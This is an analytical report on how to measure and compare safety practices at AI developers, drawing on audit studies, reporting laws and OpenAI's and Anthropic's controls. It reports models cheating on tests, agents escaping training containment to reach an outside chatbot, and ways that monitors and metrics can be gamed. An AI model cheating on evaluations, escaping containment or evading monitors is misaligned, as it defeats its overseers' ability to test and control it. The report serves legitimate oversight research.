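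In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, published advice for outside evaluators. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends checking automated scores against human judgement on a representative sample. It also recommends using the same scoring rules for every model, even when evaluators adapt their prompts to bring out each model's best performance. But it excludes the interpretation of results and does not directly cover tests of AI agents, safeguards or models' tendency to misbehave, so it offers little help with scoring Sol's cheating.

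OpenAI's playbook is more specific about cheating. It asks evaluators to report which successes they disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on that decision. METR's three estimates for Sol largely do this. OpenAI also asks evaluators to run at least a baseline test of its models through Codex, its coding tool. OpenAI has a conflict of interest in recommending how others should test its models, but following this advice would tend to raise a model's measured ability, which could make the model look more dangerous as well as more useful.

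*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance, based on how much an auditor can verify:

1. An auditor spends a few weeks or months testing one system, with some internal documents and interviews.
2. The work takes months or longer. The auditor repeats some of the developer's own tests, examines records of safety decisions and interviews staff in several departments.
3. The auditor has access to the models' inner workings over several years and can examine any area of concern.
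4. Continuous checks aim to detect even deliberate deception by the developer.

The paper recommends the first level for leading AI developers in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. It considers the other two not yet feasible. Researchers could use the levels to compare evaluators with similar access, but they do not measure how well an auditor uses that access. The paper counts METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first audits at the lowest level, but three of its authors work at METR, so this is not an independent judgement.

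Regulators are still deciding what to require. In June 2026 the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) asked experts how independent and well qualified outside evaluators should be.

### Evidence from pollution audits and factory inspections

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested whether auditors report more truthfully when they do not depend on the companies they audit (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). The experiment covered 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where plants normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. An independent agency repeated a random 20 per cent of the measurements, and in the second year auditors' pay depended partly on their accuracy.

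Under the old system, auditors falsely reported pollution below the legal limit in 29 per cent of audits. False reports were 80 per cent less likely under the new system, and the plants responded by reducing their pollution. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one. An AI evaluator's unusually accurate findings may likewise result from unusually good terms rather than anything unusual about the evaluator. If so, others could copy its methods without matching its results.

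The old system had strict rules on paper. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. But the regulator thought the audits were too unreliable to use and barely reviewed them. AI evaluation standards could fail the same way if nobody checks the work.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Gujarat's problem was also cruder than AI evaluators' dependence on future invitations, because the usual audit fee was often too low to cover the required measurements. A proposal published by Tech Policy Press would have AI companies pay into a common fund for independent assessments, starting with money from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. This resembles Gujarat's central fund, but evaluators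 would still depend on the companies if the companies chose them or controlled their access.

Familiarity with a company may also weaken scrutiny. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) compared government inspections of American medical device factories with later product recalls. Inspection results predicted recalls reliably at first but became unreliable as an inspector gained experience of the same factory. Regardless of the inspection result, the risk of a recall was 21 per cent higher after an inspector's second visit than after the first, and 57 per cent higher after the third.

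Inspectors may grow less critical, or factories may relax when they know the inspector. But the study was observational, and the regulator may have sent inspectors back more often to factories that already had problems. The figure for third visits is also less certain, because the online appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* records only 171, compared with 3,197 first visits. INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017) reports an estimate that rotating inspectors would prevent about 100 recalls a year for an extra $800,000 in travel costs. Rotation would be harder in AI, where there are few evaluators and each needs time to understand a developer's systems. The study also measured only inspectors' experience with the particular factory they were inspecting, so it does not show that general expertise is unhelpful.

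In Gujarat, the independent agency could check an auditor by measuring the same pollutants in the same place. Researchers could check AI evaluators by planting known flaws in some models and sending these, mixed with unaltered models, to several evaluators without revealing which are which. This would measure both missed flaws and false alarms, but the researchers would need to plant many flaws, because if one evaluator found 15 out of 20 and another found 10, the difference could be due to chance. The planted flaws would also have to resemble those that arise in ordinary training, because an evaluator good at finding deliberate sabotage may be poor at noticing unintended behaviour.

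## What the cases share and how a study of AI organizations could be built

Researchers could plant flaws to measure AI evaluators on an outcome that occurs often and can be checked independently. The heart attack study had such an outcome, but most studies of organizations do not. The table compares the main cases on this and other conditions.

| Case | Units compared | How often the outcome occurs | Independent measurement | Similar constraints | Visible practices | Result of spreading them |
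|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack treatment times | 365 hospitals | With every patient | Yes, a national source | Mostly | Yes | Much faster treatment; effect on deaths uncertain |
| Child nutrition | Families in poor communities | Growth over months | Yes, in the trials | Yes | Yes | Better feeding, less consistent gains in growth |
| Hand hygiene in Brazil | 2 hospital units | Many times a day | Yes, electronic counters | Yes | Yes | Hand cleaning nearly doubled and infections fell |
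| Infections in Dallas | 6 wards | 255 in two years | Yes, the research team | Yes | Partly | No detectable effect on infections |
| The Berkeley studies | 3 organizations | Disasters almost never | No | No | Yes | Untested |
| Nuclear plants | 63 sites | Shutdowns sometimes, meltdowns never | Partly, the regulator | Mostly | Through a staff survey | Untested |
| Admired companies | 11 to 43 companies | Profits every year | Yes, accounts and share prices | Partly | Through press reports and interviews | Untested |
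| AI developers | 9 in the AI Safety Index | Rule-breaking in tests often, serious incidents rarely | Tests yes, incidents mostly no | No | Partly | Unknown |

Treatment times and hand hygiene improved most clearly. In both cases the outcome occurred every day, a machine or an outside source recorded it, and other teams could copy the recommended steps. Two units were enough to reveal a big change in hand cleaning, but separating the effects of different practices took hundreds of hospitals. Because there are few AI developers, they might improve by copying each other without learning which of the copied practices helped.

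A study needs more than a frequent, well-measured outcome. Companies report profits every year, but the people who described the admired companies' practices already knew how profitable those companies were. The conditions in the table are only hypotheses, since they come from a few cases, some of which are famous because they went well.

AI developers partly meet the conditions. Outsiders can test a model thousands of times, and developers publish more about their practices than they used to. But there are few developers, and they differ greatly in money, users and the capability of their models.

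Practices seem to spread between AI organizations. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practices drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies almost always become more interested in those practices. He has a stake in this account because it supports his argument that Anthropic improves the whole industry. If he is right, the practices that spread fastest are those that appeal to job candidates, whether or not they reduce harm.

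### The design of a study

A study could follow model releases instead of companies, in seven steps:

1. List every release by every developer over the next two years, including any that a developer later withdraws.
2. Publish the outcomes, the practices of interest and the rule for choosing outliers before any results come in.
3. Have at least two outside evaluators test every release under the same conditions, and repeat the tests on new tasks.
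4. Select releases that do well repeatedly, after allowing for capability and use, and choose ordinary and poor releases as comparators.
5. Have observers who do not know the results record what each developer did for each release.
6. Choose a few hypotheses and test them on later releases, not on the ones that suggested them.
7. Ask developers to try the practices that pass, if possible in experiments, and measure the outcomes again.

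Nine developers with six releases each would provide 54 releases, but releases from the same company resemble each other. If results from the same company had a correlation of 0.5, the 54 releases would give about as much information on a company-wide practice as 15 independent ones. Following more releases from the same nine companies would add little.

The gain is larger for practices that vary between releases, such as how long the developer spends fixing faults. Suppose Developer A spends a long time on repairs for five of its six releases, and its models break rules in 3 per cent of tests after long repairs and 4 per cent after short ones. Developer B spends a long time on repairs for only one of its six releases, and its rates are 15 and 20 per cent. Pooling all the releases gives 5 per cent after long repairs and 17.3 per cent after short ones, a difference of 12.3 points, but the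 differences within the companies are only 1 and 5 points. Most of the pooled difference comes from A being better than B for other reasons, so the study should compare each release with others from the same company.

A study could also compare research teams within a company. They share managers and funding, which makes the comparison fairer, but they also share tools and talk to each other, so a good practice may spread to the comparison teams before the study ends.

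#### Outcomes and outliers

The study would measure four outcomes, each covering a different danger: the rate of cheating in tests, the effort needed to find a universal jailbreak, the number of serious unsanctioned actions per million agent-hours of ordinary use, and the share of legitimate requests that the model refuses. Measuring refusals avoids rewarding a model that is safe only because it does very little.

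Baxter and Lawton advise treating a site as a positive deviant only if it does well consistently, keeps improving or succeeds on several measures. They also recommend statistical process control, which separates ordinary variation from variation that probably has a specific cause. Suppose models cheat in 10 per cent of runs on average and evaluators test each one 400 times. Chance would keep nearly all ordinary models within three standard errors of the average, between 5.5 and 14.5 per cent, so a model that cheated in 3 per cent of runs would stand out but one at 6 per cent would not. If repeated attempts at the same tasks made the 400 runs equivalent to only 133 independent ones, the limits would widen to 2.2 and 17.8 per cent. The model at 3 per cent would then fall within the limits and would have to repeat its result on new tasks before anyone studied it as an outlier.

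Statistics will not reveal every unfair advantage. Baxter and Lawton imagine researchers who pick out five excellent maternity units, then learn from local doctors and midwives that one is a specialist centre with extra money and the best junior doctors. Evaluators' staff could similarly tell researchers that a release did well because it could not use some of the tools available to the others.

#### Observers who do not know the results

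Anyone who knows the AI industry also knows which companies have good reputations, and this could bias how observers record each company's practices. Observers could avoid some of this bias by recording practices before the test results exist. Assistants could also remove the names of companies and models from the documents, though an expert might still recognize them.

Two observers should code the same evidence separately, and the researchers should correct the observers' rate of agreement for chance. If each observer answers "yes" in 80 per cent of cases, they will agree 68 per cent of the time by chance alone, so 90 per cent agreement is less impressive than it looks. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, divides the improvement over chance (22 points) by the largest possible improvement (32 points), which gives 0.69.

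METR's comparison of safety policies is a starting point for the coding. It records, for example, that nine of the twelve policies set capability thresholds and eleven cover the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Policies alone cannot show what a company does. Interviews may not be enough either, because people are often poor at explaining how they succeed, as Baxter and Lawton find. Observers would need to watch some release decisions as they happen.

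### Practices that observers could record

Seven practices are specific enough to compare, though a developer could manipulate each of them.

| Practice | Where to find it | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Time between the final safety test and release | Dated model reports and evaluators' records | Change the model after the test, or call an early test final |
| Authority to stop a release | Safety frameworks, records of decisions, staff interviews | Give someone the title but overrule them informally |
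| Share of staff and computing power spent on safety | Personnel and computing records | Relabel product work as safety research |
| Outside evaluators' access | Contracts and the evaluators' own accounts | Invite many evaluators for a few days each |
| Share of agent activity under monitoring | System logs and planted incidents | Leave risky work out of the total, or ignore the alerts |
| Time to escalate a warning | Alert logs | Start the clock late, or set the monitors to raise fewer alerts |
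| Staff safety reports and turnover | Reporting channels, personnel records, exit interviews | Discourage complaints, or pay departing staff to keep quiet |

A long interval between the final test and release gives a developer time to fix faults, but also to change the model so much that the test no longer applies. Observers should therefore check that the developer released the version it tested. They should also record when staff began using the model, since the Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before broad internal use.

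Past decisions are more informative than titles about who has the authority to stop a release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets leaders reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice, so observers would want to know how often they have done so. Observers would also want to know how often the group recommended a delay, because a low number of rejections could simply mean that it rarely did.

Spending on safety is hard to define. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models. A developer that uses 30 units of computing power to run monitored models would therefore use about six more to monitor them. If its engineers could do the same monitoring with three units, it would spend less on safety without becoming less safe. Researchers would also need access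 to internal accounts. *Frontier AI Auditing* says that auditors should receive information that includes records of how a company allocates computing power.

According to the same OpenAI document, before August 2026 the company concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, which was its staff's use of models and its most advanced training runs. The attack on Hugging Face came from an evaluation, which fell into neither category. A developer could therefore monitor 90 per cent of its agents' activity and still leave out the part most likely to go wrong.

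Escalation has several steps, and a study should time each one. OpenAI's August rules aim for an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting a concern. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes an incident on 20 September in which an agent in training reached an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began looking into it three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, staff took about five times as long as it allowed.

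In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. It could have saved hours in September if staff spent most of the two and a half hours trying to shut the job down, but it would have saved little time if they were mostly deciding what to do.

Staff reports are ambiguous too. Baxter and Lawton cite a National Health Service survey that asks staff whether their organization acts to stop errors from happening again. Staff might agree because the organization punishes everyone who makes a mistake. Many safety reports at an AI developer could mean it has many problems or that its staff trust managers to fix them. Low turnover could mean staff are satisfied or that they would lose valuable shares by leaving. Interviews with current and former staff could help separate these explanations.

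### Data from new reporting laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI all require the companies they cover to produce safety frameworks and incident reports. The California entries below draw on the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* and the Center for AI Safety's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. The New York entries draw on *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* and a summary by the law firm Davis Polk.

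| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025, for companies that sign |
| Safety framework | Publish it, review it yearly and publish changes within 30 days | Publish it and follow it | Send it to the EU's AI Office; publish a summary where this helps to manage risks |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

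California's 30-day rule may be the most useful for research, because it will produce a dated record of changes to each company's commitments. For each new frontier model, developers there must also publish a report describing the role of any outside evaluators, which would help researchers record evaluators' access. The law prohibits false statements about catastrophic risks, so these documents should be more reliable than voluntary ones, though a company can still mislead by leaving things out.

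Incident reports will be less useful. According to Counsel Stack, which reproduces the Californian statute, a report must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. These items do not include how many hours the model had been running, which is needed to calculate an incident rate, or when the first warning appeared and who noticed it. The Future of Privacy Forum lists a model deliberately evading its developer's safeguards among the reportable incidents, but on Lemieux and Abouzeid's reading of the law, few of the 2026 incidents would qualify.

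Much of the information will also stay confidential. Every three months, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The California Legislature's *SB 53* lets developers submit these summaries confidentially and exempts certain reports from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office must publish a yearly account of incidents, but the information will be anonymized and combined, so researchers could not use it to compare companies.

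New York may supply more information. *What rules has New York placed on AI* (2025) reports that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will evaluate large developers and publish annual reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's rulemaking power under the final act as broad, so the department might be able to require companies to report agent-hours and detection times with each incident. The 72-hour deadline would also show whether companies can report faster than California requires, although early reports are more likely to be wrong about the cause.

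Once these laws require every large developer to publish a safety framework, researchers can no longer compare large developers that have one with those that do not. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the RAISE Act applies to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Researchers could use smaller companies for comparison, but these also have less money and fewer users. Companies may also write one document for several regulators, as OpenAI did with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers both Californian and European requirements. As frameworks become more alike, researchers will have to look for differences in how companies carry them out.

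### Changes of practice at OpenAI and Anthropic

If a developer adopts a practice on a known date, researchers can compare the developer's results before and after. This rules out lasting differences between companies, such as size and location, as explanations for a change in results, but other things may change at the same time.

#### OpenAI's controls on frontier training

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the company's safeguards at three stages. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating models and monitoring them. When staff start using a model in their work, the company relies more on the model's training, filters and monitoring, and after public release it adds investigations of suspicious use. Most of the controls on research started before the paper was published, so the publication date would be a poor dividing line for a study.

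| Date in 2026 | Change at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| 18 August | Announces wider monitoring and a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward |
| 20 September to 1 October | Stops training and evaluating its most capable models after the agent reaches an outside chatbot |
| 23 October | Announces that it trains frontier models in offline environments |
| 9 November | Announces Control Room |
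| 18 November | Publishes the overview of all three stages |

These are mostly announcement dates, and engineers may have introduced the controls weeks earlier. Researchers would need internal records to find out when each control began to cover each kind of work.

The September escape also shows why a short follow-up is risky. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the improvements OpenAI made after the July attack were insufficient. In a study that compared July with early September, they might have looked successful. Suppose that without better controls an escape would happen about once every two months. By the rule of three, OpenAI would need to go six months without one, until late April 2027, before chance became an unlikely explanation for the lack of escapes since October. This assumes the agents did as much risky work as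 before.

Comparing OpenAI with a similar developer that doesn't use offline training would help. Suppose OpenAI's containment failures fell from eight to two per million agent-hours while the other developer's fell from six to four. A difference-in-differences estimate subtracts the second fall from the first, so it would attribute a reduction of four failures per million agent-hours to OpenAI's controls, instead of six. This works only if the two companies' failure rates would otherwise have followed the same trend. That is doubtful because other developers also tightened their controls after the July attack, and any comparison company's models would differ from OpenAI's.

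Several other changes could distort the result:

- **Detection.** OpenAI expanded its monitoring at the same time. If it used to detect 3 of 10 escapes and now detects 4 of 5, recorded escapes will rise although the true number has halved.
- **Activity.** The pauses reduced the amount of training, so fewer incidents would have occurred even without new controls.
- **Capability.** Newer models may be better at escaping, which would hide a benefit from the controls, or better behaved, which would exaggerate it.
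- **Timing.** OpenAI introduced the controls after an unusually bad summer, so some improvement was likely anyway through regression to the mean.

Deliberate attacks would provide evidence faster than waiting for escapes. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company used its strongest models to test its own containment by looking for ways to break out of isolated computers, reach the internet and communicate between separate tasks. An outside researcher could run the same set of attacks against the old and new environments. This would measure containment directly, regardless of how many agents tried to escape that month. It would not show whether staff respond well when containment fails.

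OpenAI has used a similar method to test a monitoring system for models that work on long tasks. It replayed a small set of cases in which a model had misbehaved, this time with new safeguards, and caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. It judged the actions the safeguards missed to be of low severity. Replaying the same cases keeps the difficulty of the work constant. But engineers may have designed the safeguards with these cases in mind, so a stronger test would use cases they had never seen.

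OpenAI could also have learned more from the way it restarted its research. After the July attack, it reviewed each type of work separately and moved it to more secure systems before letting it resume. It moved safety research first and applied the strictest controls to the most capable models, so the early and late groups were not comparable. A company that introduces a new control gradually could randomize the order among tasks of similar risk and use the tasks still waiting as a comparison group. This would be acceptable only for work safe enough to continue without the control.

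Researchers may soon have better records of individual training runs. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If OpenAI does this consistently, researchers could compare many dated safety arguments from one company instead of relying on a single annual policy.

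#### Anthropic's 14-day wait

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. Häggström (2026) quotes the commitment in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

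The wait has a clear length and applies to one company, but its effect on safety will be hard to measure. The wait is meant to slow capability research, so researchers could record how much that research slowed and how many serious faults Anthropic found and fixed during the 14 days, rather than use an accident rate as the main outcome. They would then need to check whether the company would have found the same faults without waiting. If staff still used the previous model for capability research, the wait might do little to slow it.

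Anthropic also has to decide when training ends and which models advance the frontier. A company could weaken a rule like this by using an unfinished version of the model before the rule's time period begins, or by classifying a new model as a minor update. Observers would therefore need the date each version was first used for any research.

The wait also coincided with other changes. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic was delaying the training of its next model as well. Amodei adds that embedded outside evaluators have begun work at the company. If Anthropic finds more faults in its next model, the evaluators could be the reason. A White House accord recommends similar steps, so other companies may soon make the same change, which would leave fewer of them to compare with Anthropic.

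Häggström considers the wait far too short to matter and wants development to stop. He assumes that self-improving AI might need six more generations to reach a dangerous level, in which case six waits would add at most 84 days. Amodei presents the wait as a small first step, so they disagree mainly about how much delay would be enough. A before-and-after study could estimate what each extra day of waiting achieves, especially if Anthropic chose at random between waits of, say, 14 and 28 days for each model, but it could not settle that disagreement. With only a few frontier models a year, the study would take several years.

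### Secrecy, competition law and Goodhart's law

Most of the records such a study needs are private. Published documents cannot replace them, because companies choose what to publish. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes Amodei admitting that although Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Some secrecy is justified, since a detailed account of gaps in monitoring would help attackers.

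*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests ways around this. A few members of the research team could examine the most sensitive records at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement, or an AI system could summarize records that no outsider may read. It also proposes letting companies correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. Developers would have to agree to these terms before the study began. Otherwise those with bad results could withdraw, leaving only companies with good results in the published sample.

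Competition law limits what rivals can share or agree. Developers could be accused of collusion if they told each other their release dates and computing budgets, or if they agreed to delay their models. An independent body could reduce the risk by collecting old data from each company separately and publishing only combined figures. Under guidance from 1996, American competition authorities would normally accept a survey of health care prices or wages if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, at least five providers contributed to each figure, and no provider accounted for more than a quarter of any figure. The authorities withdrew the guidance in 2023, and AI developers might struggle to meet its conditions anyway, because one large company could account for more than a quarter of all agent activity. Researchers would need legal advice, and perhaps a regulator's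 approval, before they started.

Goodhart's law holds that a measure loses its value when people use it as a target. Suppose a developer receives 100 alerts a month and resolves 70 of them within 30 minutes. If regulators published the percentage resolved within 30 minutes, managers could set the monitors to ignore the ambiguous activity that produced the other 30 alerts. The developer would then resolve every alert on time but miss more real problems.

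Pairing measures makes them harder to game. A study could report response times alongside the share of planted incidents that the monitors catch, so a company that silenced its alerts would do worse on the second measure. Researchers could also vary the planted incidents and keep some test tasks secret, and auditors could check a random sample of the original records. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that audit findings expire when the facts behind them change, so a company could not rely on an old result after altering its models or staff.

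Records from before the study are especially valuable, because nobody had a reason to tailor them to its measures. Developers could preserve their 2026 alert logs, release decisions and computing records now, even if they are not yet willing to share them.
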